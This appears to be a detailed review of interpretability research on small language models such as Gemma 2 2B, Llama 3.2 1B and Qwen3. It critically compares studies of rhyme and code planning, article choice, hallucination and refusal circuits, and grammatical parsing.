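In the wider test on 25 poems, the researchers injected the features for "rabbit" and "green", and the injection worked 70% of the time. With the "green" feature, the model continued "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One poem with the "rabbit" feature ended in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal and not just the word.

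The researchers found no planned-word features in about half of their poems. Either their CLT missed the features or Haiku didn't plan in those poems. Jacopin points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) that the researchers also published no steering strength or baseline probability for the position test. Anyone who repeats the test therefore has to guess the settings.

### What counts as planning

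Predicting a later word from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its future tokens are easy to predict, but it doesn't need to plan them.

In a more realistic test, they asked several models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal, and trained a small network to predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt. The predictions were good for Llama 3 8B, so its activations contained information about the animal. But the activations had little effect on which animal the models wrote. When the researchers replaced them with activations from a different prompt, the models they tested switched to that prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

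Hanna and Ameisen therefore say that a model plans for a token or concept $t$ only if it has an internal representation of $t$ that does two things:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output $t$ more than one token later.
- **Backward planning:** the representation causes the model to write a context that suits $t$.

Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and this may be why it outputs "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would output "is" in between, whatever the capital was.

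Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, give criteria that a partly automatic procedure can check. Let $y_n$ be the next token, $y_m$ a later one, and $d_f$ the decoder vector of a feature at an earlier position. The feature counts as planning for $y_m$ if it meets both of these criteria:

- **Future-token encoding:** $y_m$ is among the $K$ tokens that $d_f$ promotes most.
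- **Precursor influence:** replacing the residual stream vector $h$ at that position with $h - \alpha d_f$ changes $y_n$, changes at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$, and removes $y_m$ from the output.

If a feature promotes $y_m$ but affects it only just before the model outputs it, they call this improvisation.

Nainani and colleagues' definition requires only that the words leading up to the planned word change, while Hanna and Ameisen's requires that those words prepare for it. If suppressing a "rabbit" feature turned Haiku's line into "He ran home through the quiet rain", that would meet the criterion of precursor influence, but it wouldn't show that Haiku had written "like a starving" to prepare for "rabbit".

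### Gemma's "crunchy habit"

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot prompt to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The rhyme is correct, but "crunchy" fits a carrot better than a habit. We would expect this mismatch if the model had chosen the rhyme late.

They used SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on the outputs of Gemma's MLPs. For each word of the line, they looked for a set of features that could recover at least 60% of Gemma's original prediction with all other features switched off. None of the features in these sets met both of their criteria. The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step. Unlike in Haiku, suppressing them earlier didn't change the words in between.

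The set behind "habit" contained about 26,000 features, counting a feature separately at each position. Some respond to sounds such as "et", and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". Nainani and colleagues hypothesize that these sound and theme cues combine at the end of the line to select the rhyme.

This evidence comes from only one poem. Even if Gemma planned as often as Haiku appears to, a test on a single poem would show no planning about half the time. The SAEs were also trained on the base model, so they may miss features that matter in the instruction-tuned model.

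### Plans in code

Using the same procedure, Nainani and colleagues did find planning in Gemma when it wrote code. They took the first 60 short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark that the instruction-tuned model solved. They classified the model's behavior as planning on 13 and improvisation on 11. They could not clearly classify the other 36, for example because the later token already appeared in the prompt or because suppressing the features produced nonsense.

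In one exercise, Gemma has to form the largest number it can from a list of digits. Features that promote "sort" are already active just before Gemma starts its solution by writing "digits". Suppressing these features makes Gemma start with "max" instead, and it then never sorts the digits and gets the wrong answer. This is consistent with Gemma planning to sort, because it has to name the list before it can sort it.

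Another example is less convincing. The exercise asks for the $n$th tetrahedral number, which is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Features that promote the later "2" meet both criteria just before Gemma writes the formula's opening bracket, and suppressing them makes Gemma write a different, incorrect function. The procedure traces this plan back to a first-layer feature on the word "find" in the instructions. But the instructions appear to follow the pattern "Write a function to find ...". If so, Gemma hadn't yet read which number to compute, and a feature active at that point can't represent a plan for this formula. The criteria may therefore also pick up features that affect the later text without representing a plan for it.

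The base model solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. Even with so few exercises, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But the planning exercises may be harder. The instruction-tuned model's perfect score isn't a useful comparison, because the researchers chose exercises it could solve.

The base model also had planning features, but some were for the wrong token. For the tetrahedral number, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign that belonged to an incorrect formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan.

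### Planning one word ahead

Choosing between "a" and "an" is a much easier test than rhyming, because the model has to plan only one word ahead. It must already represent "accountant" to correctly continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which required "an".

Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80%. A similar test used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is". The small models wrote "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number but didn't use it in time to choose the verb.

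Attribution graphs showed that features for the planned word, such as "accountant", were active before the model wrote the article. To find these features automatically, Hanna and Ameisen looked for ones active on the last word of the prompt that either promoted the planned word or had it in at least five of the ten passages that activated them most. Setting these features to zero reduced the probability of "an" where the model had been right. Boosting them helped where it had been wrong, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change made much difference when the correct article was "a", presumably because the models choose "a" by default. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

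The smallest models rarely had any active planning features. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer when they wrongly chose "a" than when they correctly chose "an", while the largest had many in both cases. Hanna and Ameisen call the mid-sized models' mechanism nascent.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found signs of the same ability in smaller models. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen3 and Llama families. For pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart", they wrote questions that suggested one or the other and calculated the average difference in activations between the two sets. Adding this difference at the question mark changed the answer, and in every model it also shifted the proportions of "a" and "an" toward the article that fits the new noun.

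The two results are compatible, because a model can shift slightly towards "an" while still choosing "a" most of the time. The average difference also contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of questions, which may include a signal that promotes "an" directly. Hanna and Ameisen had tested for such a signal by freezing all other features, and found that it couldn't explain their results.

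With 2.6 billion parameters, Gemma 2 2B falls in size between the Qwen3 models that always chose "a" and those that sometimes chose "an". The Qwen3 results suggest that a model of Gemma's size is less likely to plan a whole line, but the two families also differ in training, so these results don't show how Gemma would do.

### Couplets in Qwen3

To test whether models plan over a whole line, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 32B write 985 opening lines on 43 topics and asked the smaller Qwen3 models to complete each couplet. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen then traced up to 100 of each model's successful rhymes.

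In the larger models, most graphs showed the same process. The model writes most of the second line with little sign of a plan. Then features that indicate the line is about to end make attention heads attend to the end of the first line. These heads carry over information about the sound of that line's last word, which makes a rhyming word more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen intervened on the end of the first line, suppressing the features for its sound and strengthening those for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This meets their condition for forward planning, but an improvising model would also pass the test if it looked back at the first line when a rhyme was due, because it would find the altered sound there. Only evidence of backward planning can separate the two explanations.

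To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the steered and the original lines, then asked the steered models to finish them. If the models had prepared for the new rhyme, they should have found it more easily after the steered lines, but they did equally well with both. In the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, steering changed the middle of the line no more than random sampling did.

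In a few graphs from the larger models, however, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night", so the model may have planned a short phrase. When the researchers added such features to neutral stories, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote a coherent sentence that suitably prepared for the word in at most about 10% of cases.

Hanna and Ameisen used PLTs, as they state in an appendix, and found little of the backward planning that Anthropic had seen in Haiku. Jacopin gets both points wrong by citing their study as a reproduction of rhyme planning with CLTs.

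### Steering Gemma and Llama at the newline

Jacopin's September 2026 preprint comes closest to repeating Anthropic's position test on the library's two original models. It covers the base versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two small Qwen3 models. For Gemma and Llama, Jacopin used the open CLTs that circuit-tracer offers.

In Jacopin's main experiment, Gemma's prompt was a four-line poem missing its last word. The third line ends in "about", and the fourth stops after "And found a hidden passage".

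Jacopin suppressed features that promote rhymes for "about", injected one that promotes "around", and repeated this at every position and at eight strengths. At the last token, the probability of "around" rose from almost zero to 0.482. In Llama, a similar intervention raised the injected word's probability to 0.853. Steering at any newline had no effect in either model. In the Qwen3 models, the injected word's probability never reached 0.01, a difference Jacopin attributes to the transcoders.

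As in Haiku, steering worked at only one position, but this does not show planning. The token right after that position was the rhyme itself, so a feature that promotes "around" could raise that word's probability directly. Randomly chosen features also had their strongest effect at the last token in most trials, although the effect was much smaller. In an earlier paper, Jacopin described this result as a replication of Anthropic's, but now withdraws that reading.

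In a second experiment, Jacopin gave the models a whole line to plan by cutting the poems off after the third line, steering at the newline, and letting the models write the fourth. A third experiment, on Gemma only, used no features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, and copied the newline's activations at every layer from one poem into the other. If Gemma stored its plan there, the fourth line should have switched to the other poem's rhyme.

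| Measurement | Model | Without the intervention | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the injected word, steering at the last token | Gemma | 0.00000005 | 0.482 |
| | Llama | 0.000001 | 0.853 |
| New lines that open with the injected word, steering at the newline | Gemma | 0 of 720 | 703 of 720 |
| | Llama | 1 of 540 | 470 of 540 |
| New lines that end in the injected rhyme, steering at the newline | Gemma | 21 of 720 | 38 of 720 |
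| | Llama | 0 of 540 | 4 of 540 |
| New lines that end in the other poem's rhyme, after copying the newline | Gemma | 4 of 1,260 | 11 of 1,260 |

The Gemma steering figures are for the CLT with 426,000 features. The intervention at the newline was strong, but it affected the start of the line instead of the end. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out," which begins with the injected word and still rhymes with "about".

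The increase from 21 to 38 lines isn't evidence of planning either, because "around" belongs to the injected rhyme group and some lines repeated it at the end. Without lines that end in "around", the counts are 17 and 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Jacopin also argues that steering removed rhymes that Gemma would otherwise have produced. Among lines without the word "around", 17 ended in the injected rhyme before steering and none did afterwards. But steering put "around" into 703 of the 720 lines, leaving only 17 without it. At the original rate, fewer than one of those would have had the rhyme, so finding none is weak evidence that steering removed any.

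### Were these the right features to steer?

Jacopin compared each feature's decoder vector with the vocabulary and kept the features whose vectors point towards a single rhyming word or group of words. This favours features that make the model output a word immediately, so it isn't surprising that injecting one at the newline makes the model output that word next.

Anthropic found its planning features by tracing the graph back from a rhyme. Injecting them at the newline changed how the next line ended but didn't make Haiku output "rabbit" immediately. Hanna and Ameisen likewise describe the planning features in Qwen3 as ordinary features for a word or concept. Gemma may have features of this kind that aren't the ones that promote the word most strongly. If so, Jacopin's search would have missed them.

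He also checked all the features active at the newline, on one prompt for each combination of model, CLT and rhyme. In Gemma, none of them pointed to the coming rhyme. In Llama, about 1% did, compared with 2% at mid-line positions. But this check also relies on decoder vectors, so it has the same limitation.

Jacopin explains the choice by saying that no software can draw attribution graphs for these CLTs on consumer hardware, but this is incorrect for Gemma. Ten months earlier, Hanna and colleagues had published a trace of the Dallas prompt, made using circuit-tracer and the CLT of 2.5 million features, which is one of the sets in Jacopin's study. Jacopin also checked his own code against circuit-tracer. The library can leave the decoders on disk, and the encoder vectors of the smaller Gemma CLT take up about 2 GB, so he could probably have traced his poems with that CLT on his 16 GB graphics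 card. None of the four papers includes an attribution graph of a couplet on Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B.

Copying the newline's activations gives the strongest evidence against a plan in Gemma because it doesn't require choosing features. Without any intervention, Gemma rhymed with the third line in 357 of the 1,260 new lines. If the newline alone determined the rhyme, a similar number should have switched to the other poem's rhyme, but only 11 did. Llama rhymed too rarely on these poems for Jacopin to run the test.

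Even this doesn't rule out a plan at the newline, because the last word of the third line was still in place and Gemma could have taken the rhyme from it, whatever the newline contained. In Haiku, intervening on the newline changed the rhyme even though the original word was still there. But Anthropic added chosen features, at a strength it did not publish, while Jacopin copied activations at their natural strength. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether Haiku would pass Jacopin's test.

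### Why steering vectors give a different picture

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with at least one billion parameters. They used ten groups of rhymes, with 105 opening lines for each. To steer a couplet from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they took the average activations $\bar h$ at one position in the lines of each group and added

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{-ight}} - \bar h_{\text{-ing}})$$

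to the residual stream at that position. They tried this at the last word of the first line and at the newline after it, using whichever layer worked best.

Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in all the models, and most of them used the new rhyme about as often as they had rhymed before. But a model that improvises, choosing its rhyme only at the end of the line, would also switch to the new rhyme, because the vector makes "wing" look like a word that ends in "-ight". Hanna and Ameisen's test of forward planning has the same weakness.

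Maar and colleagues have better evidence that models choose the earlier words in a line to lead up to the rhyme. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To measure this effect, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. There was no longer a first line to rhyme with, yet all the models chose a word from the original rhyme group more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering, they chose a word from the new rhyme group at close to the same rate.

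Hanna and Ameisen left the first line unchanged and kept steering while the model finished the next line. The steering may have been strong enough to produce the new rhyme after any context, which would hide a small amount of preparation. Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive, but it doesn't show how far ahead the model prepared. "Bathed in a golden" suits "light" well, and a model could start to favour such a phrase three or four words before the end. That would still be planning, but over a much shorter distance than in Haiku, where the candidate words were active before the line began.

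The analysis of Gemma 2 9B also suggests that most of the computation for the rhyme happens late in the second line. Two attention heads accounted for between 59% and 93% of the steering effect in the four couplets examined. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect the next word only towards the end of the second line.

Maar and colleagues' results at the newline agree with Jacopin's. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, so Gemma 2 2B doesn't seem to store a rhyme at the line break the way Haiku does. Jacopin suggests that Gemma 2 2B may be too small, and the effect in Gemma 2 9B, a larger model from the same family, supports this. But size can't be the whole explanation, because newline steering had no pronounced effect in some much larger models, such as Qwen3 32B.

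## Have the refusal and hallucination circuits been found in the small models?

Researchers have found parts of both circuits in Gemma 2 2B, but apparently not all of either. They have used SAEs to identify Gemma features for familiar and unfamiliar names, and others for harm and refusal, and have shown that changing these features changes whether Gemma answers. Nobody seems to have published an attribution graph that reproduces either of Haiku's circuits in Gemma, or any comparable study of Llama 3.2 1B.

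### How Haiku declines to answer what it doesn't know

Language models hallucinate, or make up false information, partly because their initial training teaches them to continue text plausibly. Given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continues with "Pickleball". Batkin is a made-up name, but a sentence like this usually ends with a sport, so a guess is a reasonable continuation. Later training discourages such guesses when the model is answering a user, so Haiku apologises when a user asks about Batkin.

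Lindsey and colleagues traced the first word of that apology. Sports-related features promoted the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or lacks the information to reply. They received input from features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, so the researchers describe declining as Haiku's default. The "can't answer" features were also promoted by "unknown name" features, which seem to be active on any name unless something suppresses them.

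For Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive. Features for Jordan inhibited them directly and also activated a group of "known answer" features that inhibited them.

To test this account, the researchers set each group to a multiple of its highest normal activation:

| Question about | Group changed | Strength | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | "I", starting an apology (99.7%) |
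| Batkin | Known answer | 5 | Chess (51%), Tennis (14%) |
| Batkin | Can't answer | −10 | Chess (39%) |
| Batkin | Unknown name | −20 | Chess (88%) |
| Jordan | None | – | Basketball (99.9%) |
| Jordan | Can't answer | 20 | "I", starting a refusal (54%), Basketball (34%) |
| Jordan | Known answer | −20 | Words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" (91%) |
| Jordan | Unknown name | 20 | Basketball (99%) |

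The researchers made Haiku guess a sport for Batkin. They could also make it start to decline the Jordan question, which it normally answers correctly, but this took 20 times the normal activation and still left "Basketball" at 34%.

The "unknown name" features fit the account least well. Suppressing them stopped Haiku from apologizing when asked about Batkin, but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't use them to make it decline the Jordan question before the model broke down.

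The same circuit may explain some real hallucinations. Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the Claude study's authors. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active on Karpathy's name, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper. When they activated these features in the Batson question, Haiku eventually invented a book called "The Batson Principle". Haiku therefore seems to have recognised Karpathy's name and answered as if it knew his papers.

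### How Haiku refuses a harmful request

Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not with both, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. In the graph for this refusal, features for the two chemicals activate features for the danger of mixing them. These danger features and features for a user's request together activate a group of features for harmful requests in general. That group activates refusal features, which promote "I", the first word of Haiku's usual "I apologize".

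Two interventions separated the representation of the danger from the refusal. Suppressing the danger features weakened the later groups of features, and Haiku no longer refused. Suppressing only the general harmful-request features also prevented the immediate refusal, but the danger features stayed active and could still influence the text, and Haiku wrote something closer to a safety announcement than an advertisement.

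Haiku also has features for warning a user, which the assistant and refusal features normally inhibit. When the researchers suppressed the features for the conversation format, Haiku began with a warning instead of an apology. They suspect that training favoured the standard apology so strongly that it suppresses otherwise appropriate warnings.

For this circuit, Lindsey and colleagues also traced 200 harmful requests and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Haiku refused. By estimating how strongly features are connected across many texts, they found that features for particular harms feed into the general harmful-request features. The refusal features formed several loose clusters, which suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no signal.

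### A base model seldom refuses

The refusal and hallucination circuits both depend on training that a base model hasn't had. A researcher who wants to study refusal in Gemma 2 2B therefore needs its instruction-tuned version, but the open transcoders don't match that version.

The library's notebook for this combination is gemma_it_demo. The README by Hanna and colleagues describes it in one line and gives no measure of how well the transcoders fit. A user could estimate the loss of fit by comparing replacement scores for the two versions of Gemma on the same prompts.

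There is better evidence that SAEs trained on a base model transfer well to its tuned version. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, cite earlier findings of this, and their own checks agreed. This doesn't settle the question for transcoders, which have a harder task. An SAE can still describe the tuned model's activations as long as that model uses the same directions, but a transcoder has to approximate how the MLP maps inputs to outputs, and tuning can change that mapping.

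If tuning trains an MLP to turn a feature for poison into a signal to refuse, the base model's transcoder could still detect poison but would not produce the new signal. That signal would end up in an error node, and the graph would lack the connection the researcher was looking for. This is a real risk if, as Lindsey and colleagues suspect, later training connects separate dangers to refusal.

### Known and unknown names in Gemma

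Four months before the Claude papers, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Do I Know This Entity?* that Gemma 2 2B has features that distinguish names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. They asked the base model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if Gemma got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they excluded the rest.

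They then used Google DeepMind's SAEs to see which features were active on the last token of each name. Each feature $j$ received a score for unknown names,

$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

where $f_j$ is the share of names on which the feature is active. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. The score for known names is the same difference with the sign reversed.

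To find features that work for every kind of name, they took each feature's lowest score across the four categories and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. The scores peaked around layer 9 of 26. The best feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and the best feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

The researchers tested these features on the instruction-tuned model, using 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature made Gemma decline almost all of them, while adding the known-name feature made it decline slightly fewer. In individual examples, the unknown-name feature made Gemma decline a question about a famous basketball player, and the known-name feature made it invent facts about a fictional one.

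The added vectors were about twice as long as Gemma's own activation vector at that layer, so the results show that the features can change Gemma's behaviour, but not how much they normally contribute. Another test gives better evidence of their normal contribution because it adds nothing to the activations. The researchers altered Gemma's weights so that no part of the model could write in the unknown-name direction, and Gemma declined far fewer questions. This suggests that the tuned model uses a direction that the base model had already learned.

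Ferrando and colleagues also found that the features act partly by changing attention. Some of Gemma's later attention heads copy facts about a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to a known name, and adding the known-name feature increased it. Because this effect works through attention patterns, a circuit-tracer graph might not explain how Gemma suppresses recall of a fact, even with perfect transcoders.

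The study therefore identifies features, a causal effect and one step of a mechanism, but not the whole circuit described in Haiku. It does not identify "can't answer" features in Gemma, so it can't show whether such features are active by default or whether known names inhibit them.

Gemma's normal behaviour gives some reason to doubt that it declines by default unless it recognises a name. Without any intervention, it declined only some of the questions about unknown names, and we would expect such a default to make it decline most of them. But Gemma might have this default and still treat some unfamiliar names as familiar, much as Haiku treated Karpathy's papers as known.

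### A community attempt with circuit-tracer

*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer to Anthropic's method. It uses circuit-tracer with Google DeepMind's PLTs to draw graphs for Jordan and Batkin, but on the base version of Gemma. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Gemma gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8%. For Batkin, the most likely answer was "golf" at 12.1%, with "basketball" at 3.4%.

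When the 4,697 features that were active only for Jordan were added to the Batkin prompt at their normal strength, the probability of "basketball" rose to 8.7%. At twice that strength, it reached 12.5%, making "basketball" the most likely answer. At five times the normal strength, it fell to 1.6% as Gemma's predictions broke down.

The post presents this as evidence that features for recognising a person can induce a hallucination. A simpler explanation is that the 4,697 features include some for basketball, so adding them supplies the answer. Anthropic's test avoided this problem by using features for knowing an answer in general. Activating them made Haiku name chess, which is unrelated to Jordan. We would expect this if the features only removed the barrier to guessing. Base Gemma has no such barrier in this prompt, since it already guesses "golf".

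The author also switched off the 4,697 Jordan features, which lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but switching off the same number of random features had about the same effect. A smaller group of 106 features was active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein, but not for the invented people. Switching off this group reduced the correct prediction by 1.8%, compared with 7.0% for random features, and the author concludes that the group isn't the entity-recognition circuit. But the random set had 535 features, about five times as many, and the shared group had a slightly larger effect per feature, so this comparison doesn't rule the group out.

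A third result resembles the inhibition in Haiku but provides no evidence of extra inhibition for unknown names. Batkin's graph had about 43% more negative edges than Jordan's (9.7 million compared with 6.8 million), but it also had more active features (7,035 compared with 5,804). Because the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of features, the extra features alone would predict about 47% more edges.

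The post also lists Gemma's lack of a default refusal as a difference from Haiku. However, Gemma is a base model in this comparison and Haiku is a tuned one, and Haiku also guesses when it is only continuing a sentence. The experiments show that a very large set of features can affect the answer, but they don't identify a circuit for recognising names or test for one that declines to answer.

One example resembles Haiku's mistake about Karpathy. In Arabic, base Gemma gave "Dubai" a probability of 31.9% as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but only 2.8% as the location of an invented tower. Gemma seems to distinguish the famous name from the invented one even though its answer is wrong, so features for familiar names don't guarantee a correct answer.

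### From harm to refusal in Gemma

Yeo and colleagues provide the best evidence for part of the harmful-request circuit. They studied the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which is much larger than Llama 3.2 1B. They first calculated a refusal direction, the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then estimated which of the SAE features pointing in a similar direction had the largest effect on whether the model begins its reply with "I", as in "I cannot help".

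They repeated this for seven categories of harmful request. In Gemma, seven features appeared in the results for every category. The researchers treat these as refusal features, and the features that appeared for only some categories as representing specific harms.

Suppressing the harm features in Gemma weakened the refusal features, as expected if Gemma works like Haiku. The activation of the refusal features fell by 48%, compared with 5% when the researchers suppressed a set of random features 100 times larger. The probability of "I" dropped by 0.71, compared with 0.06 for the random set. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activation of the refusal features fell by 51%, compared with 19% when the researchers suppressed random features. As in Haiku, the refusal features were most active at the end of the prompt, on the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply.

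This is causal evidence that one group of features drives another. However, Yeo and colleagues chose both groups for their alignment with the refusal direction. Suppressing a "harm" feature therefore also removes some of the refusal direction, which could weaken the later features whether or not the first feature represents harm. Random features don't control for this because most of them aren't aligned with the refusal direction. A fairer control would use features that are equally aligned with it but unrelated to the harm in the request.

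The experiment also doesn't separate recognising a request as harmful in general from deciding to refuse it, two steps that Anthropic found in Haiku. Gemma's seven shared features could be doing either or both. Yeo and colleagues report that some of the features they selected were hard to interpret or didn't seem relevant, and recommend training SAEs on tuned models.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) also uses SAEs to separate features that many kinds of refusal share from those specific to one kind. It selects features with a score adapted from Ferrando and colleagues, which compares how often a feature is active when a model refuses a harmful request and when it answers a harmless one. It then intervenes on the selected features to test whether they affect refusal. This provides evidence about the features and their effects but doesn't trace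 how one feature activates the next.

### Features for the wording of a refusal

A feature can affect refusal without being involved in the decision to refuse. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks down a small model's refusal direction into SAE features. Most of them concern the style of a refusal, such as hedging, politeness, apology and official language. Only one produces the opening word of the refusal, and the causal effect comes from that word.

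In any study that measures refusal by its first word, a feature that promotes "I" may score highly because it starts a standard phrase, even if earlier features have already determined whether the model will refuse. Anthropic also traced Haiku's refusals back from "I", but its graphs and interventions included the earlier steps.

The same paper compares 147 refusals with 402 wrong answers and finds no feature that marks an answer as made up. This fits Anthropic's account of Haiku, in which the model can hallucinate without any special signal, simply because its "can't answer" features are too weak.

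A model may still represent its own uncertainty. Ferrando and colleagues looked for this in the instruction-tuned version of the first-generation Gemma 2B, which predates Gemma 2 2B. They found a feature whose activation just before the answer tended to differ between correct and incorrect replies. In ordinary text, the feature responds to statements such as "remains under investigation", said of the cause of a fire. Given one correct and one incorrect reply, its activation would tell which was which about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But Gemma had answered all of these questions, so the signal was not enough to make it decline.

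### What a full reproduction would need

Hanna and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that nobody had systematically studied refusal using circuits. The later SAE work addresses a narrower question. To test whether Gemma has Haiku's default-refusal circuit, a researcher would choose a question about an invented person that the tuned model declines to answer, then trace the first word of the model's reply. The graph would need to show features for the conversation format activating "can't answer" features.

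The next step is harder because circuit-tracer includes only active features in its graph. If a familiar name switches the "can't answer" features off completely, they and the edges that inhibit them will be missing. The researcher would have to identify these features using the invented name, measure their activation with the familiar one, and check whether suppressing the "known answer" features reactivates them.

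Gemma 3 may suit this test better. The library's README lists transcoders for its base and instruction-tuned versions, in sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A researcher could trace the same refusal in a tuned model twice, once with each set of transcoders. If the "can't answer" or harmful-request features appeared only with the set made for the tuned model, their absence from a graph of tuned Gemma 2 2B would be weak evidence that the model lacks them.

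## What else have the graphs shown about grammar, spelling and numbers?

Small models have features for the parts of a sentence, the letters in a word and the size of a number. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues call the behaviours and mechanisms found in small models 'often less "exciting" than those found on Haiku'. But researchers had already studied several of these tasks with other methods, so they can compare the graphs with earlier results. The two mostly agree on grammar but agree less on numbers, which may be because of the transcoders.

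### Subjects, objects and the ends of clauses

The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" has two readings. In "Because the suspect changed the file, he was arrested", the file is the object of "changed". In "Because the suspect changed the file was discarded", the first clause ends at "changed", and the file is the subject of the second clause. A model has to favour one reading to continue the fragment.

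Lindsey and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 1B has features that mark the end of a clause and features that mark a sentence's subject. Intervening on them changes how the model continues an ambiguous fragment about a suspect. (The report treats "the suspect" as the ambiguous noun, but it is the subject of "changed" in both readings.) The report gives no graph or figures for this result, which it credits to Hanna and Mueller (2024). *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* used a different kind of feature, from SAEs, and studied Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70m, a research model with 70 million parameters. The detailed evidence is therefore about Gemma, and the claim about Llama rests on a short summary.

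Hanna and Mueller mainly used two types of ambiguous fragment, with 24 examples of each. In "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" is an object if a comma comes next and a subject if "was" comes next. In "The guitarist knew the song", "the song" is an object if a full stop comes next and a subject if "was" comes next. Gemma preferred the object reading for the first type and the subject reading for the second.

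For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the difference between the two probabilities. They then labelled the most influential features by hand, 182 for the first type and 179 for the second. The early features mostly respond to particular words, and many of the later ones respond to grammatical roles.

To reverse Gemma's preference on the politician fragments, Hanna and Mueller set the subject features to 100 on the last noun and the object features to zero. "Was" then became more likely than the comma. Changing the same number of random features had no such effect. The reverse intervention on the guitarist fragments worked less well. It cut the probability of "was" to about one in a billion, but raised the probability of the full stop only from 0.000005 to 0.004. They think other continuations probably became more likely than either.

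They also measured how much of Gemma's preference the labelled features explain. Let $m$ be the difference between the logits of the two continuations. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is the average over the fragments of

$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model, $m(C)$ is the difference with all features outside the circuit switched off, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the difference with every feature switched off. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's preference. Gemma's circuits scored 0.23 and 0.07, even though the researchers left all features in the first three layers on. Getting close to 1 would take thousands of features, too many to label by hand. The subject and object features do affect Gemma's choice, but they are a small part of how it makes that choice.

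In Pythia, features for both readings were active at the same time on the ambiguous fragments, so the model seems to represent both possibilities before the next word shows which is correct. Intervening on these features also reversed Pythia's preference on nearly 8,000 further sentences of each type that were not used to find them. Hanna and Mueller did not repeat this larger test on Gemma because it would have been slow.

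After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the correct answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no, because someone else fed the boy. Gemma answered 71% of such questions correctly for the politician type and 83% for the guitarist type. The features behind its answers had almost no overlap with those behind its choice of the next word. The features that most influenced the answers simply promoted "Yes" or "No".

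Subject-verb agreement is another test of whether a model tracks grammar. "The keys on the cabinet" needs a plural verb, although the nearest noun is singular. In the circuit-tracer paper, Hanna and colleagues show Gemma 2 2B's graph for this prompt, which includes a feature that appears to be active at the ends of plural subjects. Such a feature could be active on "cabinet", a singular noun that ends a plural subject, and promote "are". They present the graph as an illustration and report no intervention on it. A graph for "The key on the cabinets" would help show whether the feature responds to a plural subject or to any plural noun in the phrase.

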